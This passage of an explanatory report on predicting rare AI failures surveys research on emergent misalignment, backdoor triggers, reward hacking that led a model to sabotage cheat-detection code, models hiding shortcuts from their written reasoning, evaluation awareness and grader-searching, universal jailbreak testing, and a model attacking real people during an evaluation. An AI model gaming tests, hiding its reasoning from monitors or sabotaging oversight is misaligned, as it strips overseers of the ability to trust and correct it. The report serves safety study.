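The term 1 − t is the share of cases in which the variable had some other value, so the record doesn't show what the new value would have done. The left side counts all of these cases as failures for d, and the right side counts them all as successes for e. If d still comes out ahead, it is better than e under every world model that fits the record.

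For the medical AI, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of them, so its worst case is 0.4 and its best case, if it also works for the other 60%, is 1.0. Treatment 0 works for half of those with high blood pressure, or 20% of all patients, so its worst case is 0.2 and its best case is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Each treatment's best case is higher than the other's worst case, so the observer cannot rule out either one, and the AI is not even weakly predictable.

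The answer would change if the new situation were already common. Suppose 90% of patients had high blood pressure, and treatment 1 worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. Across all patients, treatment 1 would work for at least 72% and treatment 0 for at most 28%, so the observer could be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1.

The formula severely limits what an observer can rule out when events are rare. When the decision has no influence on the variable, the left side cannot exceed t and the right side cannot fall below 1 − t, so the observer can rule something out only if the new value already held in more than half of the recorded cases. An AI that has observed thousands of quiet nights and no attacks is far from meeting this condition.

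Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of decisions it might make in a new one. If doctors ran a trial in which some patients took the blood-pressure drug, they would see the effects of each treatment directly, and the disagreement between A and B would disappear. Exercises and simulations do the same for an infrastructure operator, as long as they resemble the real event and the AI behaves as it would in a real one. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. Their example is an AI moved to a hospital whose patients differ in some unspecified way. Giving the AI and the observer data on the new patients provides some information, but in this example still not enough to predict the AI's decision.

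### Agents outside the theorem

Theorem 1 does not cover an agent that picks something worse than its best option. Bellot and colleagues extend the result to roughly optimal agents by requiring d to beat e by a margin instead of by any amount. The observer must know how large the margin needs to be. If the agent sometimes makes large, irregular mistakes, no reasonable margin is large enough.

They also relax the other assumptions. In the medical example, the worst case for treatment 1 minus the best case for treatment 0 is −0.4, and the reverse comparison gives −0.8. If the AI's beliefs about the observed patients can be slightly wrong, the figures fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI is maximising its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health, they fall to −0.64 and −0.82. Without any known connection between the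 two measures, both figures are −1, which gives no information. Knowing the causal structure, for instance that a measured factor accounts for the link between blood pressure and recovery, tightens the bounds again.

All of these results concern guarantees. The theorem shows only that the record cannot prove model A right. A doctor might still choose model A because it seems more natural, and might usually be right. People do make such judgments about trained models, and in at least one experiment experts got them badly wrong.

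### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave GPT-4o further training on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained no opinions about people, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, some of which said that AI should enslave humans or offered dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

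This effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same flawed code when the user's request explained that it was for a class on computer security. The effect therefore depended on what kind of assistant would have written the flawed code in that context, not on the code alone.

The effect could also stay hidden. The researchers trained another version to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the request. Without the marker, it gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions less than 0.1% of the time, so an evaluator who did not know about the marker would have approved it. With the marker, it gave misaligned answers more often than the version trained on insecure code throughout.

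Before publication, the researchers asked other experts to predict the results, and the experts did not expect them. Deep learning theory describes some regularities in how networks respond to further training. Nguyen mentions, for example, that networks retrained on new data tend to forget what they had learned before. But none of these regularities implied that training a model to program badly would change its views on human freedom.

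Later work has repeated the finding with other models and training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters. Betley and colleagues' results had varied a good deal between models, and GPT-4o mini showed almost no effect unless they asked for answers in the form of code.

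In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an explanation by comparing models' internal activity before and after the harmful training. They found patterns that were also active when the model processed text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening the main pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, the model already contains many characters learned from human writing, and the training examples make one of them more prominent. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

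These experiments used deliberately harmful training data, so their rates are weak evidence about ordinary products. An Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), came closer to normal practice. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks taken from Anthropic's own training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage other work. When asked to help with code meant to detect cheating, it tried to weaken that code in 12% of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other work, although the model continued to cheat.

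An operator cannot assume that training a model further on one subject leaves its behaviour on others unchanged. A water company that adapts a model to its maintenance records would test it on maintenance, but would have little reason to check how it now responds to a shutdown instruction or a request from a stranger.

### Systematic and irregular errors

Harmful training changed GPT-4o in a consistent direction, but the misaligned model still answered most questions normally. Errors that recur in every run are easier to plan for, as the consistency scores of Rabanser and colleagues reflect, but every copy of the system will make the same errors.

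Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more capable systems would tend to make irregular errors, whereas much of the worry about advanced AI is that it would pursue a wrong goal very consistently. Humans are apparently the most intelligent animals, yet they are inconsistent and often work against their own aims, which Sohl-Dickstein called being a "hot mess". In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal on language models in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

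They ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 when nearly all the error comes from scatter.

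If a program passes a test with probability p and otherwise fails, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore p. Over many equally weighted tests, it is the chance that a program which failed would have passed if the model had written it again. Hägele and colleagues used this kind of calculation for programming tasks and a related formula for multiple-choice questions.

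The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind those of late 2026. Their tasks were taking science and general-knowledge exams, fixing faults in real software, and answering questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty might have explained this. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were more incoherent but about as accurate.

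Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors became less consistent, if anything, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

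Hägele and colleagues conclude from this that failures of advanced AI on long tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM objects that the measure does not support this conclusion. A model with a tiny error rate would score close to 1 if its few errors were scattered, yet it might still pursue a goal extremely well. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0. RobertM also points out that in most of the experiments larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones.

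*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions that paper's result on reasoning length. A long argument may make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one does. If so, the questions themselves would make the answers vary more, whichever model was answering.

One of the researchers replied on the forum LessWrong that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, and that some of the writing had overstated what it implied, especially for superintelligence. The researcher promised revisions but defended the finding on length as extremely robust, and preferred measured trends to thought experiments as a guide to future systems.

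The correlation between length and scatter looks solid for these models. The forecast about advanced AI is much weaker, and it depends on the training objective being right. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks rewarded what people wanted, but when the objective is wrong, they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve. The Anthropic model that learned to cheat was trained on a wrong objective of this kind.

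An operator can reduce the variance in a system's answers by averaging several answers to the same question. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so four answers left a quarter of it, but bias stayed the same. The method suits an advisory system that has time to answer several times. It's of little use to an agent that has already acted, for example by opening a valve, because that action can't be averaged with alternatives. Longer reasoning limits also reduced incoherence a little in every model except Sonnet 4.

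### Reading a model's written reasoning

Bellot and colleagues' limits apply to an observer who sees only the agent's actions and their results. Doctors who could look inside the medical AI might find out whether it had model A or model B. The easiest place to look is the chain of thought that many models write before they answer or act.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour. They call the method promising but imperfect, and possibly fragile, because development decisions could make the chain of thought less informative.

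Google had an accident of this kind while training a model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, so a supervisor who watched only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, which is easier than giving them up. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

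Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such mistake. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model has to write down its intermediate steps to solve a problem, a reader has a chance to follow them, but as the model becomes able to do more without writing, it can leave more of those steps out of the text.

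### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers study the network itself. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. These determine the next word, but people cannot interpret them directly.

Some researchers hoped to break a network down into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce its behaviour. Success would have made prediction much easier, because engineers could have worked out what a model would do in a new situation as they do with a pump controller. Two leading teams have since moved away from that aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change, which Lindsey announced in December 2026, because a complete account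 of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult and the team wanted work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

Translating activations into ordinary language has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from those words alone. Both copies receive a reward when the reconstruction is close to the original. Leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions tend to become more informative during training.

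Anthropic used this method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally registered that it was being evaluated but did not mention it in its output. In a separate test, researchers deliberately misaligned a model, and automated investigators were better at finding what was wrong with it when they used this method.

However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the describing copy could in principle use phrases that help the reconstructing copy but mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implied.

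Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. To build it, researchers measure how small changes at an intermediate layer affect the output, then average the results over many positions in a text. Some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and largely discarding the groups that gave poor readings. In their preliminary results, the new version more reliably found the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning.

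Anthropic already builds monitors on tools of this sort and runs them on models in use, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) explains that many techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

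Reading the agent's activations predicts its behaviour less far ahead than the water company wanted. A monitor that detects that the agent is about to restart a pump without permission may be able to block the command if the warning comes early enough, even in a situation that nobody foresaw. But the activations exist only once the agent is processing that situation or a test that closely imitates it, so without such a test the company has no activations to read before the night when both pumps fail.

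## How far testing can bound rare failures

The water company could use a simulator to rehearse the night when both pumps fail and watch what the agent does. If the agent behaves well in 100 rehearsals, the company can rule out a fault that appears half the time, but not one that appears once in 1,000 such nights. Such rare faults carry tail risk, the risk from outcomes that are very rare per use but severe. How rare a fault the company can rule out depends on the number of rehearsals and how closely they resemble real use.

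### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a system fails independently with probability p on each use. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the system fails once.

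Even a failure rate of one in a million uses may be too high. If people use the system a million times a day, it would fail once a day on average, and the chance of at least one failure on any given day would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

The bound also means that a system with no failures in n trials could still fail about three times in the next n. If the water company's agent sorts 1,000 maintenance requests a month for a year without a serious error, the company can't rule out three serious errors in the following year. To bring the bound below 0.01 expected errors a year, the agent would need a clean record of 3.6 million requests, which would take 300 years at that rate.

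### Ultra-reliable software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours isn't excessive. If one critical system met that target on each of 1,000 aircraft, the fleet would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

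Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test for extremely high reliability. They calculated the average time to the first failure for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight.

| Copies running at once | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
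| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testing can go faster for AI because models are easy to copy and many AI systems answer separate questions instead of running continuously. Butler and Finelli found that testing takes much less time if the system seldom receives an input in use and each test is quick. With one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, testing takes 1.3 years on one computer, and 100 computers could finish it in five days. But an agent's task may last for hours, and somebody has to decide whether each result was right, which is easy for a sum but hard for a recommendation about a suspected outbreak.

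Repairing faults as testing finds them has diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

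Butler and Finelli extended the trend in one experimental program to the point where the program would meet the aircraft standard. Testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

These calculations assume that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, and that only another long period without failures would show that it had not. The problem is at least as serious for a language model, because its developer usually repairs it by training it further, and the experiments on emergent misalignment showed that narrow training can change behaviour on unrelated subjects. Tests from before the repair may provide little evidence of how the model will behave afterwards.

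According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for systems at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What prior knowledge and proof can add

The 3/n bound uses only the test results. Engineers usually know more than that, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine what they already believe with those results.

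Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who knows nothing about the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the system a probability of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another million is only 0.1%. An observer who wants even odds of a billion clean hours first has to watch a billion.

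Prior knowledge changes the formula. In the simplest version, it counts as b extra hours of failure-free running, so after a clean test of t₀ hours, the probability of running another t hours without failure becomes (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). An observer whose prior belief is equivalent to a million hours gives even odds of a million failure-free hours before any testing. A clean test of 1,000 hours raises the million only to 1,001,000. Almost all the observer's confidence comes from the prior belief, so the observer needs a good reason for holding that belief.

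A developer's record is one possible reason for confidence in a new system. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the probability that the next system will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this probability is 92%. The formula assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. The assumption is even harder to defend when a company moves from one AI model to a larger one trained on different data. Littlewood and Strigini also found that adding a long failure-free test to a good record improves confidence, but not dramatically.

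A mathematical proof can show more than testing can, because it covers every case its assumptions allow. However, a proof may contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem where a proof had yet done so. The proof of the seL4 kernel came 16 years later.

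Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, but engineers can prove properties of the ordinary code around it. If they prove that the code limiting a valve is correct, for instance, they don't need millions of trials to show that the AI will never open the valve at high pressure. They still need an accurate pressure sensor and the right limit.

### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

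An ordinary test records only whether the system failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing.

Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, it may refuse a harmful request 999 times and comply once. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by repeating the query many times. For one exact answer, the tester can find the probability more quickly by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word fragment of that answer.

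The queries with the highest elicitation probabilities carry much of the risk. A test with 1,000 queries is unlikely to include the worst query that a million users will send, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad that query will be. They first turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p, from −2.6 when p is one in a million to −1.5 when p is 1% and 0.4 when p is 50%.

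Next, they look at how quickly high scores become rare. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, shows that the highest values from many different sources follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel. If S(x) is the share of queries with a score above x, then for high scores

log S(x) = ax + b

This is a straight line, and its slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The researchers estimate a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

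Finally, they extend the line. Among n queries, the worst should have a score near Q, the value that a share 1/n of all queries exceed. Putting this share into the equation gives

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) equals −log n, it follows that

Q = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper prints this last step with the sign of b reversed.) They then convert the score back into a probability using p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

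For example, suppose a test gives a = −5 and b = −18. The forecasts are then as follows.

| Number of queries | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 2.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failure. The line nevertheless predicts that somebody among a million users will send a query that triggers the failure about one time in ten. With the same value at 1,000 queries, that forecast would be about 20% if the slope were −4 and about 5% if it were −6.

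Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

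Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer feel safe. The straight-line method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time, and its underestimates tended to be larger. The bell curve mostly reflects ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to extreme ones.

Many small risks add up, so the worst query is not the only concern. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

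After studying harmful requests, the researchers tested for misbehaviour that no user asked for. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant, and multiple-choice questions that offered it a chance to gain power or avoid shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it has tools and a real task.

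The line depends on only ten points, so an unlucky sample can tilt it. The largest forecasts were for about a thousand times as many queries as the test used. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but they could not check this without running that many queries. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so their results show the effect of asking more queries, not different ones.

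### Making rare outputs common enough to count

To use this method, a tester needs the elicitation probability of each query, and measuring a small probability takes many attempts. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester has to ask about 10,000 times to see one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) present a way to estimate such probabilities with fewer attempts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

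The first experiment showed how much a test can miss when it collects only one answer per request. It gave five small, safety-trained language models 313 harmful requests, worded plainly and without tricks to get round that training. Each model answered each request once by choosing its most probable words, then 10,000 more times with random draws. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful.

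| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For many of these requests, nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's 10,000 answers were harmless, so its figure of 74% does not mean that it usually complied. A developer who made each request once would have judged the model safe on more than 98% of them and seen no difference between it and Qwen2.5-7B.

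To avoid asking 10,000 times, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. This version gives harmful answers often, so a few hundred attempts produce plenty of them. The researchers then correct for the shift. They weight each harmful answer by

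(probability of this answer from the original model) / (probability of this answer from the unsafe version)

and average the weights over all attempts, counting harmless answers as zero.

Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model. In 500 attempts, the tester sees about 250 harmful answers and gives each a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000, the original model's true rate.

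In practice the weights vary, and a few very large ones can make the estimate unreliable. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the unsafe version close to the original. For instance, the unsafe version may write only the first few words of an answer and leave the rest to the original model. Their method matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

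With a few hundred samples, the method will probably miss a failure that the original model sometimes produces but the unsafe version almost never does. The judging model can also overlook harm. A tester needs access to the model's parameters, which an operator that rents a model over the internet does not have. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that do not reason at length, and did not test agents that work through long tasks.

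They also found that small changes in wording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They tested this by having another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Phi-4, the chance rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be nearly useless for another.

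Estimates based on many wordings were more useful. The researchers measured the risks of 30% of the reworded requests and used them to accurately predict how likely the highest risk among the rest was to exceed a given level. This was a fairly easy test, because they split the collection at random and both parts probably contained rewordings of the same original requests.

### When use differs from the test

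All these methods assume that the trials represent real use. The 3/n bound applies to the mix of situations in the test, and the failure rate can change if that mix changes. Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The theory of Bellot and colleagues implies a similar limit on predicting an agent's decisions in new situations.

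Developers can make tests more like real use by building them from past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI uses the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in the replacements as a forecast, then compares it with the rate observed after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, the forecast might be 15 in 100,000.

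Some errors were much larger. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The error came mainly from simulated tools that did not behave quite like the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix, and less from changes in what users asked. With perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

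Overall, the method predicted no better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It was more useful when rates changed substantially. Williams and colleagues could compare it with OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts in 13 such cases. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the usual test did so in 7.

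OpenAI does not expect replaying old conversations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI therefore continues to use tests that deliberately look for severe failures.

An operator of critical infrastructure may have plenty of ordinary work to replay as tests, such as old maintenance requests, but few or no records of the emergencies it most fears. It can invent emergencies, but those tests will reflect what their writers expect an emergency to look like.

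### People who search for failures

A failure rate describes how often a system fails when inputs are chosen without regard to whether they cause failures, but an attacker searches for inputs that do. Even if only one request in a billion makes a gatekeeping AI let something dangerous through, an attacker who finds that request can send it repeatedly and share it with others.

The arithmetic behind the 3/n bound also applies to repeated attacks. If a request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, somebody who sends it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator can limit the number of attempts, but the results of Angell and colleagues suggest that rewording the request may be quicker than repeating it.

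Developers therefore hire people to attack their models before release, and the effort these people need is often a better measure of protection than a failure rate. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how the institute's testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, but they could still get round the protections of every system they tested. A determined attacker can easily spend several hours, so these results support limiting what a model can reach as well as training it to refuse.

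### Models that recognise a test

Unlike aircraft software, an AI model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which can make its conduct in tests unrepresentative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models that had received more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. Some models searched the test computer for the program that would grade them.

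UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a far higher figure from one British government test a year later. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as people intend.

This finding makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but suspects that it is being tested in 960 of them. If the tester counts only the other 40, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 7.5%. Even those 40 may not be typical, and the model may have recognised some of them as tests without writing this down. The finding does not show that the model behaved differently when it considered that it might be in a test, or that it would behave badly in real use. Considering that a situation might be a test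 is weaker than concluding that it is one, and a model may have the same thought during real work.

The 96% would matter less if suspicion did not affect behaviour, so researchers have varied models' suspicion and measured the effect. According to Hobbhahn, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, saw more covert harmful behaviour when it reduced a model's awareness of being tested, and less when it increased that awareness. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used a single environment, chosen because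 it had given the most telling result before.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found an effect in the other direction. All six models it studied did worse in safety tests than on similar decisions in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. The gap was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse.

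These findings may be compatible. The line in peralice's experiment told the model both that the task was a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. If beliefs about a test's purpose matter more than the suspicion of being tested, we cannot tell from a figure such as 96% alone whether test results are too good or too bad.

Anthropic has a measure more closely tied to behaviour. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model took the situation for a test, and a judging model then decided whether these signs were connected to a concrete choice. It found such a connection in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company does little to estimate in which direction, or by how much, these choices would have differed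 if the model had not taken the situation for a test.

Written signs that a model suspects it is being tested can become less frequent from one release to the next. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found such signs in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less suspicious, or it may have put less of its suspicion in writing. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

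More realistic tests are a partial remedy. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, so it apparently could not tell the two apart. It correctly labelled almost all traditional tests. OpenAI has extended the replay method to agents by having another model imitate the tools they use, which also keeps the tested agent away from live systems.

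A model can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

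This kind of mistake is especially worrying where rehearsals greatly outnumber real events. An AI that helps interpret missile warnings would see many exercises and perhaps never an attack, so it would have good statistical grounds to treat a real attack as another exercise.

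## How an unexpected output becomes an accident, and what can stop it

An AI that takes a real missile attack for an exercise has made an error, but the error harms nobody until a person or a machine acts on it. Somebody may catch the output first. If nobody does, its effects may spread to other equipment, and people may not be able to undo them. For example, the water company's maintenance agent might decide to raise the pressure in the wrong pipe. An engineer may spot the mistake before the command goes out. Otherwise the pump speeds up and the pressure rises in every pipe connected to it. The engineer can then slow the pump, but that won't repair a main that has already burst.

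### From errors to accidents

A rough formula covers these steps:

expected accidents = uses × error rate × share not caught × share that cannot be reversed

Suppose the agent handles 12,000 requests a year and gets 1% of them wrong. When it acts alone, software checks catch half of its errors, and 10% of the rest do lasting damage. When it only advises, an engineer catches 90% of the errors. The engineer also makes changes in small steps, so only 2% of the remaining errors do lasting damage.

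| Arrangement | Errors a year | Not caught | Expected accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | 120 | 60 | 6 |
| Agent acts alone, with a model that makes a fifth as many errors | 24 | 12 | 1.2 |
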